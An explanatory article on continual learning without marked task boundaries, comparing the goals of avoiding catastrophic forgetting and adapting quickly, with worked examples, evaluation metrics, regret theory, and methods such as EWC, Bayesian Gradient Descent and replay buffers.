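# Continual learning without task boundaries: avoiding forgetting versus adapting quickly

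## What is a task boundary, and what changes when nobody marks it?

Continual learning is the part of machine learning that deals with models that keep training on data that changes over time. In most machine learning, engineers collect a large dataset, shuffle it, train a model on it in several passes and then freeze the model. Shuffling makes every small batch of training data a fair sample of everything the model has to know. A continual learner instead sees its data once, as an ordered stream, so a batch may not be a fair sample, and examples that were common early in the stream may never appear again.

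### How new training overwrites old knowledge

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the current batch of data, the gradient gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and each update moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The network uses the same weights for everything it has learned, and the loss on the current batch does not measure its error on earlier data.

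If g_new is the gradient of the loss on the new data, g_old is the gradient of the loss on the old data, and η is the step size, then one update moves the weights by −η g_new and changes the old loss by roughly −η (g_old · g_new). The old loss therefore falls when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and rises when they point in opposing directions. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduces a method that applies this test to stored examples of earlier tasks and alters any update that conflicts with them. Ordinary training doesn't check for such conflicts, and over thousands of steps the weights can drift far from any setting that solved the old problem.

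Early researchers expected new training to interfere only mildly with what a network had already learned. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier learning. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 with simple arithmetic, in an experiment described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They trained a network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got all of them right, and then on the 17 facts that involve a two. Within five training trials on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After ten trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of the ones right. People who learn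 one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting catastrophic, and the term catastrophic forgetting now means a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones.

The network forgets because of the order of the data, not because it lacks capacity. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, the same network learns both sets of data when it is trained on them mixed together.

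### Contexts, tasks and kinds of change

Suppose a music app predicts, from a song's features, whether one particular listener will play or skip it. The stream is the sequence of songs the app offers her, each with her response. Many of her responses depend on her mood, which the app never observes. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) uses a similar recommender as an example. In the paper's terms, her mood is the context, a hidden variable that determines the current distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and labels y. A task is a stretch of the stream during which the context, and therefore the distribution, stays the same. A task boundary is the moment when one task changes to another.

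The context is distinct from a task label, which is information that somebody supplies about the context. If the app has a "workout" button and the listener presses it, the app gets a task label, but her mood exists whether or not she presses it.

A change of context can lead to two kinds of drift. In what the literature on data streams calls real drift, the labels change while the inputs stay the same, so P(y|x) changes. For example, the tired listener skips a loud song that she played yesterday. In virtual drift, the inputs change while their relation to the labels stays the same, so P(x) changes. This happens when a record company releases many jazz albums and the app starts to offer them, but the listener's taste hasn't changed. Both kinds can happen together. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of credit-card fraud, where honest customers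 change their spending during the holidays while fraudsters change their tactics.

This distinction affects what "not forgetting" can mean. When only the inputs change, one function can in principle fit both the old and the new data, so a learner with enough capacity need not forget anything. When the labels change, the same song has two right answers, and no model that looks only at the song can be right in both moods, however good its memory. It has to either infer the mood and keep the two sets of answers separate, or forget the old set. The right choice depends on whether the old mood will return. Lesort and colleagues accordingly say that a model may need to remember or forget a past ground truth, depending on the use.

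Changes also differ in their timing. A phone call with bad news shifts the listener's mood at once. Over a long evening, her mood may lift gradually, with a mixture of tired and cheerful responses in between. Her taste may change over several years, passing through intermediate states that belong to neither end. Moods also recur, as when each Friday night resembles the last. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) gives each change a start and an end, so an abrupt change has zero width and a gradual one has positive width. When the width is positive, any single moment chosen as the boundary is a convention. Van de Ven and colleagues let each item in the stream come from task t with some probability, and they call the way those probabilities change over time the schedule. A clean boundary is then the special case in which one task's probability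 drops from 1 to 0 between two items while another's jumps from 0 to 1.

### The laboratory version

Most experiments use a much tidier setup than the listener's. MNIST contains small images of handwritten digits, which a modern network classifies almost perfectly when it trains on all ten digits together. Split MNIST divides them into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on) and presents the tasks one after another. Experimenters also divide CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into sequential tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used 20 tasks of five classes, but others divide it differently. The boundaries are abrupt, and tasks usually don't return. Lesort and colleagues consider this assumption of no return rarely true outside the laboratory.

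The same sequence of images can be much easier or harder to learn depending on what the model must answer at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts the possibilities into three scenarios. Suppose a network has finished all five tasks of split MNIST and now sees an 8.

- In task-incremental learning, someone tells the network that the image comes from the fifth task, so it only has to choose between 8 and 9.
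- In domain-incremental learning, the network has to say whether the digit is even or odd, the same question in every task, with no word about which pair the image came from.
- In class-incremental learning, the network must pick one of all ten digits, including pairs such as 3 and 8 that it never saw side by side in training.

Task-incremental learning is the easy case, and much of the field's early success came in this setting. Because the task is known, one could train a separate network for each task and forget nothing. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) notes the extreme case, where each task contains a single class and telling the network the task would give it the answer.

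### What disappears when nobody marks the boundary

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of help an experimenter can give a learner. Task identity specifies which behaviour is wanted now, and a boundary signal indicates when to consolidate what has been learned. The app with a workout button that stays lit has task identity, while an app that receives an anonymous alert, "something about this listener just changed", has only a boundary signal.

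In task-free learning, the learner gets neither. *LargeMonitor* (2026) describes the online form, in which the learner sees each example once, the distribution may shift abruptly or gradually, the learner is not told when a shift happens, and the model must be able to give predictions at any point in the stream. *Online Continual Learning* (Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues, 2025), a review of 81 methods, defines "online" more loosely, as learning from small batches of data in a single pass, and treats task identity as optional. A method can therefore be online and still rely on marked boundaries.

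It is clearer to treat task-free learning as a separate question from the three scenarios above, as van de Ven and colleagues do, although some papers list it as a fourth. The scenarios concern what the model must predict at test time, and any of them can occur with or without marked boundaries.

Losing the signal is awkward because many methods do something at the boundary. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) says that the vast majority of algorithms in the literature assume hard boundaries fixed in advance. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, trace where methods depend on boundaries. A network with a separate output layer for each task needs the task identity to choose which layer to train and use. Elastic weight consolidation (2017) protects old knowledge by penalising changes to important weights, which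 it identifies with an extra pass over a task's data once training on that task ends. Chaudhry and colleagues removed the extra pass by keeping a running estimate of importance, but their version still saves a copy of the estimate at the end of each task. Learning without Forgetting saves a snapshot of the whole network at the boundary, then penalises the new network when its outputs differ from the snapshot's. Replay, which trains on stored examples from earlier in the stream along with new ones, often uses the boundary to decide what to store. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method gives each task an equal share of the memory and fills it with that task's last examples.

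Suppose the music app is no longer told when the listener's mood changes, and instead saves a snapshot of itself every Sunday. If the mood changes on a Thursday, then by Sunday three days of new responses have already overwritten part of what the app had learned about the old mood, and the snapshot protects the damaged version. Saving more often does not obviously help, because each new snapshot replaces an older and possibly better one. Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, list the decisions a weight-protecting method must make when nobody marks the change: when to update the importance estimates, which data to use, and how to combine each new estimate with the old ones.

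### Keeping score

Experimenters need task boundaries even when the learner doesn't, because the standard scores are defined in terms of tasks. In a procedure that goes back to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, the experimenter tests the model on held-out examples after it finishes each task and records R(i, j), the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The table below shows invented values for the first three tasks of split MNIST in the task-incremental scenario.

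| | Test on 0/1 | Test on 2/3 | Test on 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.90 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 0.94 | 0.91 | – |
| After task 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

(0.60 + 0.75 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.77

Chaudhry and colleagues define average forgetting as the model's best earlier accuracy on a task minus its final accuracy on that task, averaged over every task except the last. Accuracy on task 1 peaked at 0.94 and ended at 0.60, a loss of 0.34. The loss on task 2 was 0.16, so average forgetting was 0.25.

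Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use a slightly different measure, backward transfer, which is the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy immediately after training on it. Its values here are −0.30 and −0.16, or −0.23 on average. The two measures differ because training on task 2 raised accuracy on task 1 from 0.90 to 0.94, and only the first measure includes the loss of that gain.

Average forgetting can be misleading in class-incremental learning because the test gets harder as classes accumulate. For this reason, the survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) does not use it as a main measure there. A model that guesses at random among the digits it has seen so far scores 50% on the first pair of digits after task 1 and 10% after task 5. The formula counts this 40-point drop as forgetting, even though the model never learned the task.

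All these scores also require knowing where the tasks begin and end, but cumulative online accuracy, the share of correct predictions along the stream, can be computed without that information.

### Stability and plasticity

Two models can have the same average accuracy but fail in opposite ways. Van de Ven and colleagues give an extreme example with two tasks. One model ends with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, while the other learns the first task perfectly and then learns nothing more. Both have a final average accuracy of 50%. French describes the underlying difficulty as designing a system that is sensitive to new input without being radically disrupted by it. The field calls this the stability–plasticity problem, where plasticity is a model's ability to learn something new and stability is its resistance to losing what it has learned.

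Chaudhry and colleagues measure the failure of plasticity as intransigence, which is the accuracy on a new task of a reference model trained on all the data so far, minus the continual learner's accuracy on that task just after training on it. Strengthening the penalty on changing old weights lowers forgetting but raises intransigence. The later survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, had the lowest intransigence of the methods it compared.

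The trade-off also appears in a single network with no protection against forgetting when the length of training varies. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained such a network on 20 tasks in sequence, each consisting of MNIST digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, final average accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, the figures were 0.43 and −0.40. Subtracting 19/20 of the backward transfer from the final average gives the average accuracy just after learning each task, which was about 0.61 for one pass and 0.81 for five. Longer training taught each task much better but lowered the final average. A network of the same design reached 0.89 when trained for five passes on the same data in shuffled order.

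Intransigence and the figures of 0.61 and 0.81 measure a model's performance after it has finished training on a task. They don't measure how many examples it needed to reach that performance, which is most of what matters for the music app because a listener may close it after three bad songs.

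## Is avoiding forgetting the same goal as adapting quickly?

The two goals are different. In the music app example, forgetting can be measured by stopping the app after a year and testing whether it still predicts the listener's responses in every mood. Adaptation can be measured by counting the songs it got wrong during that year. An app can do well on one measure and badly on the other, because the first adds up the final model's losses across all moods, while the second adds up the losses the app made as it learned.

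### Two objectives

Let θ_t stand for the model's weights after step t of a stream that lasts T steps, and let N be the number of tasks in it. A researcher who wants to avoid forgetting tries to minimise the final-model loss:

L_1(θ_T) + L_2(θ_T) + … + L_N(θ_T)

Here L_i is the average loss on held-out examples of task i. Every term uses the same weights, the ones the model has at the end of the stream. A researcher who wants fast adaptation tries to minimise the stream loss:

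ℓ_1(θ_0) + ℓ_2(θ_1) + … + ℓ_T(θ_(T−1))

Here ℓ_t is the loss on the item that arrives at step t, and each term uses the weights the model had just before it trained on that item. Final average accuracy corresponds to the final-model loss, and cumulative online accuracy to the stream loss.

Caccia and colleagues (2020), in *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)*, compare the two objectives and argue for the stream loss. One of their examples is a robot that trains in a factory and then moves into people's homes, where it encounters new surroundings and tasks. They call it unrealistic to require such a model to keep its performance on every task it has seen, particularly when its computing power is limited.

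The objectives also weight tasks differently. The final-model loss counts each task equally, however rare it is. If there are 20 moods and one of them accounts for 10 songs out of 10,000, that mood gets 5% of the weight in the final-model loss and 0.1% in the stream loss. Along the stream, the model also receives the right answer after each prediction and can correct itself, whereas a standard final test gives it no feedback.

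### When no single model can be right

Most methods for avoiding forgetting assume that, at any moment, some single setting of the weights would fit everything the model has seen so far. He, Sygnowski and colleagues (2019), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning*, point out that this fails when the right answer y depends on a hidden context c as well as on the input x:

y = f(x, c)

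A music app may have a listener who plays a loud song when cheerful and skips it when tired. Neither a larger network nor a perfect record of the past helps the app predict her response. If it replays her old responses along with the new ones, it trains on data in which the same song has both labels, and the best it can learn is that she plays the song about half the time.

He and colleagues conclude that a model cannot avoid forgetting in such a stream unless it infers the context. They therefore propose aiming for "faster remembering" instead of less forgetting, and measuring how quickly a model regains its performance on an old task once it has a cue. Their models use the last few labelled items as the cue, which works if the context stays the same for a while or changes smoothly.

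The argument applies only to tasks that conflict, and many standard test sequences contain no conflict. In split MNIST, the correct label for an image never changes, so a network that forgets the early digits has lost accuracy it could have kept. Conflict can also be partial. If two equally common contexts disagree about a fraction q of the inputs, the best single model gets 1 − q/2 of the answers right. When q is 10%, the maximum accuracy is 95%, so for a model that ends at 70%, conflict explains only 5 points of the 30-point shortfall.

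### A worked example

In the extreme case, the contexts disagree about everything. The listener has two moods, and when she is tired she skips exactly the songs she would play when cheerful. Over 1,000 songs, her mood switches 20 times, about once every 50 songs, and she spends half the time in each mood. The app gets no signal when her mood changes, but after each prediction it receives feedback on whether she played the song.

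We can compare three versions of the app. The frozen version learned her cheerful responses before the stream began and never updates. The relearning version trains on each response, keeps nothing from earlier moods, and needs 10 songs after every switch to predict correctly again. The recalling version has stored both sets of answers and needs 2 songs to identify which one applies. For simplicity, we assume that an app gets every song wrong until it has caught up and every song right after that.

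| | Errors in 1,000 songs | Cumulative online accuracy | Final test with no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| Relearning | 20 × 10 = 200 | 80% | 50% |
| Recalling | 20 × 2 = 40 | 96% | 50% |

In the final test, an experimenter asks each app about the same songs in both moods without saying which mood applies. Each app gives a song the same answer both times and is right in exactly one mood, so every app scores 50%. If the stream ends while the listener is tired, the standard forgetting score misleadingly ranks the frozen app best, although it made the most mistakes. The relearning and recalling apps have dropped from 100% to 0% on her cheerful responses, while the frozen app has lost nothing. If the experimenter instead showed each app two labelled responses before testing it in each mood, the recalling app would score 100% and the others would stay at 50%.

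*Material-Timescale Matching in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks for Continual Myoelectric Decoding* (2026) reports a small study in which the ranking of network designs changed with the objective. The networks decode people's muscle signals over successive recording sessions, and their connections imitate memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on past signals. A design with fast-changing connections scored 0.158 on adaptation and 0.165 on forgetting. A design with persistent connections adapted less, at 0.103, but also forgot less, at 0.083. A hybrid of the two came within 0.007 of the fast design on adaptation. The ranking reversed when the researchers also counted performance on earlier sessions. The hybrid needed twice as many devices, and later sessions still interfered with earlier ones.

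### Regret

An accuracy of 80% means little without knowing what a good learner could have scored on the same stream. Online learning theory, which studies learners that predict and update one item at a time, uses regret to make this comparison. Regret is the learner's total loss along the stream minus a comparator's total loss on the same items.

In the simplest version, often called static regret, the comparator is the best single model in hindsight. Martin Zinkevich showed in 2003 that when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), gradient descent can keep static regret growing no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. This holds for any sequence of data, even one that changes constantly.

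The guarantee is weak when the comparator is bad. In the worked example, the frozen app makes 500 errors but has a static regret of 0, because every fixed model makes that many. The relearning app has a static regret of −300 and the recalling app −460, because both make fewer errors than any fixed model.

Dynamic regret lets the comparator change along the stream. Here it can follow the listener's mood and make no errors, so the dynamic regret of the three apps is 500, 200 and 40. No learner can keep dynamic regret low on every possible stream, because the right answers might change at every step. Theorists therefore limit how much change they allow:

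- Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth (1998) let the comparator switch a limited number of times among n fixed predictors, which they call experts. Each switch costs the learner an amount that grows with the logarithm of n, plus something for not knowing when the switch happens.
- Zinkevich measured the total distance that the comparator's parameters move.
- Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi (2015) set a budget for the total change in the loss functions. The learner's average gap to the moving comparator can shrink to zero if the budget grows more slowly than the stream, and cannot if the two grow in proportion.

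The listener's mood keeps switching at the same rate, so the total change grows in proportion to the length of the stream. The recalling app will keep making about 4 errors per 100 songs, however long she listens.

Under these definitions, remembering an old task helps a learner only if it lowers a later loss, which happens when tasks return. Olivier Bousquet and Manfred Warmuth (2002) studied a comparator that switches back and forth within a small pool of m experts. Identifying the pool adds to their learner's loss once, and after that each switch adds about log m instead of log n, where n is the total number of experts. With a million experts and a pool of four, choosing an expert takes about 20 bits of information the first time and 2 bits once the learner knows the pool.

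Caccia and colleagues note that cumulative online accuracy resembles regret but can be calculated without working out how well an optimal model would have done. It can be used to compare learners on the same stream, but it doesn't measure how far the best of them is from optimal.

### When memory pays

How much retention helps a learner that cares only about the stream loss depends on how often old tasks return and how slow the learner is without its memory. Let p be the chance that the task after a switch is one the learner has met before, r the number of steps it needs to relearn the task, and s the number it needs to recall it. Then, as long as each task lasts longer than r steps,

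errors saved per switch = p × (r − s)

In the worked example, p is 1 and r − s is 8, so memory saves 160 errors over 20 switches, which accounts for the 16 percentage points between 80% and 96%. If only one switch in four led back to an old mood, memory would save 40 errors, or 4 points. Memory would also save little if the app relearned quickly. If the app needs 3 songs to relearn a mood and 2 to recall it, memory saves at most one song per switch, even if every switch leads back to an old mood.

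Memory also has costs that this formula leaves out. Suppose the learner always tries its old answers first and wastes w steps on them whenever the task is really new. The saving per switch is then

p × (r − s) − (1 − p) × w

With the same 10 and 2 steps and w = 2, memory does harm unless more than one in five switches return to an old task.

Protecting old knowledge takes computing time and capacity, even when that knowledge is never needed again. Caccia and colleagues argue that the extra computation in methods built to eliminate forgetting hurts their performance along the stream, and that partly forgetting a rare task frees capacity for common ones. Korte and colleagues make the same point in terms of predictability, meaning how well a learner can anticipate what comes next. Retention directly helps when the future is closely related to the past, but can waste capacity when it is not.

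*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Saurabh Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a continual learner as an agent that tries to earn as much reward as it can over a long life, with a fixed limit on computation per step. Under this objective, forgetting is not a failure in itself. Losing information that never becomes useful again does not reduce reward (p is zero in the formula), and losing information that does recur may reduce it only slightly if the agent can relearn it quickly (r is small).

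Preserved knowledge can also become misleading. *Towards Reversible Forgetting* (2026) concerns AI agents inside companies, where this can happen when a system is redesigned, a tool is retired or a rule is replaced. The paper recommends deciding which knowledge should influence the agent now, which should lie dormant and which the company should retire. Dormant knowledge stays recoverable in case an old rule comes back.

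Training only on recent data is still risky, because old data can improve accuracy on future data. *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (Jain and Shenoy, 2024) studies streams that drift slowly and tests models only on data from after the training period. Ordinary online learning in effect gives each example a weight that shrinks exponentially with age. Jain and Shenoy instead trained a second network to decide how quickly each example should lose weight, since some examples go out of date faster than others. Some social media topics, for instance, last for years while others are gone in a week. On 39 million photos spanning about a decade, where the task was to identify which part of the world a photo came from, their method improved accuracy by up to 15% in relative terms over other robust learning methods. However, the model made many passes over stored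 data, which a continual learner usually cannot do, so the result does not show whether a model can retain the benefit of old examples in its weights.

### When every task has to work at once

The calculation above assumes that each task lasts long enough for the learner to catch up. The relearning app is wrong for 10 steps of each stretch, so its accuracy over a stretch of n steps is 1 − 10/n. This is 80% at n = 50, 50% at n = 20, and 33% at n = 15, which is worse than the frozen app. The recalling app falls to the frozen app's level at n = 4. If the task can change with every item, the model has no time to adapt and must already be ready for every task, so it needs good retention to keep the stream loss low too.

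Factories can be close to this situation. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch that covers 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations entered production while earlier ones stayed in operation, so a model that learned the newest configuration and forgot the others would have failed on much of the output. Recovery would also be slow, because the labels needed for retraining may not be available until machines fail. The tasks in such a plant need not conflict. A worn part can mean different things in different products, but someone in the plant knows which product a machine is making, so the model can be given that information as an input.

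The study combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up when the data turns out worse than expected. It compared continual learning methods with plain fine-tuning, domain-adaptation methods, online learning methods and a separate model for each configuration. The continual learning methods predicted better and cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to these baselines. This is good evidence that retention can save money when old tasks remain active, since fine-tuning and online learning are the natural choices for someone who only wants to keep up with the latest data. But part of the saving may come from what the configurations have in common, because the separate models also forget nothing and still did worse.

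A plant like this requires retention, and theory suggests that perfect retention takes a great deal of memory and computation. In 2020, Jeremias Knoblauch, Hisham Husain and Tom Diethe proved the result stated in the title of their paper, *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*. In their setup, each task has a set of acceptable weights, and an optimal learner must always hold weights that are acceptable for every task so far.

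A model with a single weight shows why this takes so much memory. Suppose any value from 0 to 10 solves task 1, any value from 4 to 20 solves task 2, and the learner settles on 5. Then task 3 arrives, which needs a value from 8 to 12. A learner that stored only the number 5, and not the whole range from 4 to 10, cannot tell that 9 would solve all three tasks while 11 would fail the first. In a neural network with millions of weights, the acceptable region can have a very complicated shape, and a learner that must be ready for any next task has to store enough to reconstruct it. Finding a point inside the region is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. If two tasks conflict outright, their ranges do not overlap and no amount of memory helps. He and colleagues describe this case.

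The theorem is about learners that must be optimal for any sequence of tasks. A factory needs less than that, because it can accept a model that is slightly worse than optimal on some products, and its next product usually resembles the last one. The theorem still rules out a general method that never forgets and stores almost nothing. Korte and colleagues add that such results assume the stream is already divided into tasks. In a stream without marked boundaries, someone has to decide what counts as a task before "acceptable for every task" has a meaning.

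How much retention slows new learning depends on the method. Penalizing changes to old weights does slow it, but storing old cases may not. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a system that keeps revising an AI agent for company workflows as feedback comes in from production. Its developers ran four rounds of updates, each on 210 cases from a 15-day window, both with and without storing the cases from earlier rounds. Without the stored cases, the pass rate on old cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7. Performance on new cases was about the same either way, so storing old cases did not noticeably hurt adaptation, at least over two months.

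Many factories' machines produce too much sensor data to store it all. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this at Bosch, reconstructing old training examples from the trained network and mixing them with the new data. They report large gains on Bosch's machining data, so at least some of the data a plant cannot store may be recoverable from its model.

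## How do methods that prevent forgetting work without task boundaries?

Most methods for preventing forgetting perform some of their computation when a task ends. Without task boundaries, they have to spread this computation over every training step or use the data to decide when to do it.

A model with a single weight θ shows how each method affects learning after a change. The old task's loss is ½θ², minimized at 0, and the new task's loss is ½(θ − 1)², minimized at 1. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 closes a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, so ten steps on the new task move θ from 0 to 0.65. The two tasks conflict completely in this model, but a real network has many other weights, and the methods below rely on some of them being free to learn the new task.

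### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i when the old task ended, F_i is the importance of that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which introduced the method, justifies the penalty with Bayesian reasoning. After the old task, a probability distribution over the weights contains everything the task's data revealed about them. EWC approximates this distribution with a bell curve centred on θ*, and F_i describes how narrow the curve is for weight i.

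The estimate of F_i is the squared gradient of the log-probability of the answer with respect to weight i, averaged over examples from the old task. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 examples gave a stable estimate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Standard EWC needs the task boundary because it estimates F and records θ* when a task ends.

In the one-weight model with λF = 3, the total gradient on the new task is (θ − 1) + 3θ. The first step after the change is as large as it would be without the penalty, because the penalty's gradient is zero at θ*. But the penalty's gradient grows as θ moves away from θ*, and the weight stops at θ = 0.25, a quarter of the way to its new target.

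Aljundi and colleagues removed the boundary from a related method, Memory Aware Synapses. It uses the same penalty but measures importance by how strongly the network's output reacts to a small change in each weight, which requires no labels. Their online version works as follows:

1. The system keeps a sliding window of the five most recent losses.
2. When the mean and the variance of the window both fall below fixed thresholds, the loss has reached a plateau. The system then re-estimates the importance of each weight and saves the current weights as the new θ*.
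3. It does not look for another plateau until it has seen a peak, which means that the window's mean has risen above the last plateau's mean by more than one standard deviation.

The last few examples in a stream may be unrepresentative, so the system estimates each parameter's importance on a small buffer of the examples with the highest loss. It averages each new estimate with all the earlier ones, because adding them up would make the penalties grow until training became unstable.

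In the main experiment, a face-recognition network trained on six episodes of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* in order, using an annotator's labels for whether two successive face tracks showed the same person. Plain online training raised accuracy by 20% at first, but accuracy began to fall after the third episode. With the penalty, accuracy kept rising and by the end matched that of a network trained once on the same data in shuffled order. A network trained on several passes over the shuffled data was only 8% better. Both the plain network and the one with the penalty also trained on the buffer of hard examples, and in a separate test each did worse without it.

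The plateau rule assumes that the loss settles between changes. If the distribution drifts so slowly that the loss never peaks, the system keeps using its old importance estimates. If the distribution changes again before the loss settles, the system never consolidates what it learned in between. Other methods detect changes from the data instead of the loss. For example, *Similarity-Based Adaptation for Task-Aware and Task-Free Continual Learning* (Adel, 2024) finds boundaries by comparing new data with earlier data.

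Aljundi and colleagues also report that their method sometimes slows adaptation, especially when new data are much more informative than old data. Plain online learning adapted faster but was less stable. They conclude that the better choice depends on how quickly the data change.

### Turning uncertainty into a learning rate

Bayesian Gradient Descent avoids having to choose a moment at all. Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, give each weight two numbers, a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i that expresses how uncertain the weight is. After every batch, the distribution over the weights becomes the starting point for the next batch, so no step depends on a task ending. The updates are

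μ_i ← μ_i − η σ_i² E[∂L/∂θ_i]

σ_i ← σ_i √(1 + (½ σ_i G_i)²) − ½ σ_i² G_i, where G_i = E[ε_i ∂L/∂θ_i]

The algorithm computes the averages E by drawing several random versions of the weights, θ_i = μ_i + σ_i ε_i, where ε_i is standard normal noise. G_i is roughly σ_i times the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends as weight i changes. Where the loss curves upwards like a bowl, G_i is positive and σ_i shrinks. Since the step in μ_i is proportional to σ_i², a weight whose σ has shrunk tenfold moves 100 times more slowly.

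Zeno and colleagues tested this on permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of the digit images in its own fixed way. Every σ started at 0.06. After the first task, most were still close to that value, but a small fraction were much lower. That fraction grew with each task as more weights became committed.

The one-weight model shows what this does to adaptation. Suppose the updates follow Bayes' rule exactly, and every example has the same curvature. After N old examples and n new ones, the mean is then at

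μ = n / (N + n)

After 1,000 old examples, ten new ones move the weight only 1% of the way to the value that fits them, and moving it halfway takes 1,000 new ones. This is because Bayes' rule assumes that all the data come from one unchanging problem, so each new example counts as much as each old one. In Bayesian Gradient Descent, σ can grow again where the loss curves downwards, which lets the weight change faster, but the update doesn't reset σ when the task changes.

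In one test, the method kept a high average accuracy on permuted-MNIST tasks that blended gradually into each other. In another test, with abrupt and unmarked changes, it performed about as well as two methods that were told when each task ended. That comparison used 300 passes over each task's data, so it doesn't show that the method can learn from a single pass. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (2020) later improved on existing methods by following the Bayes update more closely.

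Split MNIST was much harder when the network had to choose among all ten digits. Zeno and colleagues compared their results with published ones. They also tested a trick that trains only the output units for the digits in the current batch, so learning a new digit does not directly suppress the outputs for old ones.

| Method | Final average accuracy | With the output trick |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 19.5% | 52.7% |
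| EWC | 19.8% | 38.0% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 19.5% | 60.4% |
| Bayesian Gradient Descent | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Training on all digits together | 97.5% | – |

A network that remembers only the last two digits it learned scores about 20%, so none of these methods prevented forgetting on its own. With the trick, Bayesian Gradient Descent did worse than plain gradient descent.

### Replay from a buffer

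Replay needs a boundary only to decide what to store, and a technique from the 1980s, reservoir sampling, removes even that. The buffer has room for m items and keeps the first m that arrive. When item number n arrives, the algorithm stores it with probability m/n, deleting a randomly chosen item to make room. Any item already in the buffer therefore survives that arrival with probability 1 − 1/n. For an item that arrived at position j, after the first m, the probability of still being in the buffer after N items is

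(m/j) × (j/(j+1)) × ((j+1)/(j+2)) × … × ((N−1)/N) = m/N

Reservoir sampling gives every item in the stream the same chance of being in the buffer, without needing to know where tasks begin or how long the stream will be. But rare tasks get few places. If a music app has 200 places for 10,000 songs, and the listener was in a certain mood for only ten of them, there is about a four in five chance that the buffer contains none of those ten. Giving each task an equal share of the buffer would protect the rare mood, but it requires knowing which task each song belongs to.

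Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, store the network's output along with each example. The outputs are logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. They hold more information than a label, such as that a particular 2 looks somewhat like a 3. The method, DER++, minimises

L_new + α ‖z − h(x)‖² + β ℓ(y, f(x))

where z is the stored output, h(x) is the current output for the same example, and ℓ is the ordinary loss on the stored label y. Both extra terms are averages over examples from the buffer. DER++ needs no snapshot of the network at a boundary, because it records each output when the example enters the buffer. An example that arrives just after an abrupt change may get a poor stored output, because the network has not yet learned the new task, so the label term is there to correct it.

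The main test split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes, and the network had to choose among all ten classes at the end. With 200 stored images, plain replay reached 44.8% accuracy and DER++ reached 64.9%, compared with 19.6% for training without protection against forgetting and 92.2% for training on all five tasks at once. With 5,120 stored images the gap narrowed, with plain replay at 82.5% and DER++ at 85.2%. The networks trained for 50 passes over each task's data, so the experiment did not test learning from a single pass.

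Buzzega and colleagues also built MNIST-360, a stream that comes closer to the task-free setting. It shows two consecutive digits at a time, rotates the images by a steadily growing angle, and goes through nine pairs of digits three times. The network sees each image once. Plain training scored 19%. At three buffer sizes, plain replay scored 49%, 65% and 75%, and DER++ scored 54%, 70% and 76%. Training on all the data together reached 83%.

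In the one-weight model, suppose each update gives equal weight to new data and to the buffer. Just after the change, the buffer contains only old examples, so the two losses balance at θ = 0.5. The weight reaches 0.5 quickly, then moves further only as new examples replace old ones in the buffer. After 1,000 old examples and 1,000 new ones, half the buffer is new and the balance point is 0.75.

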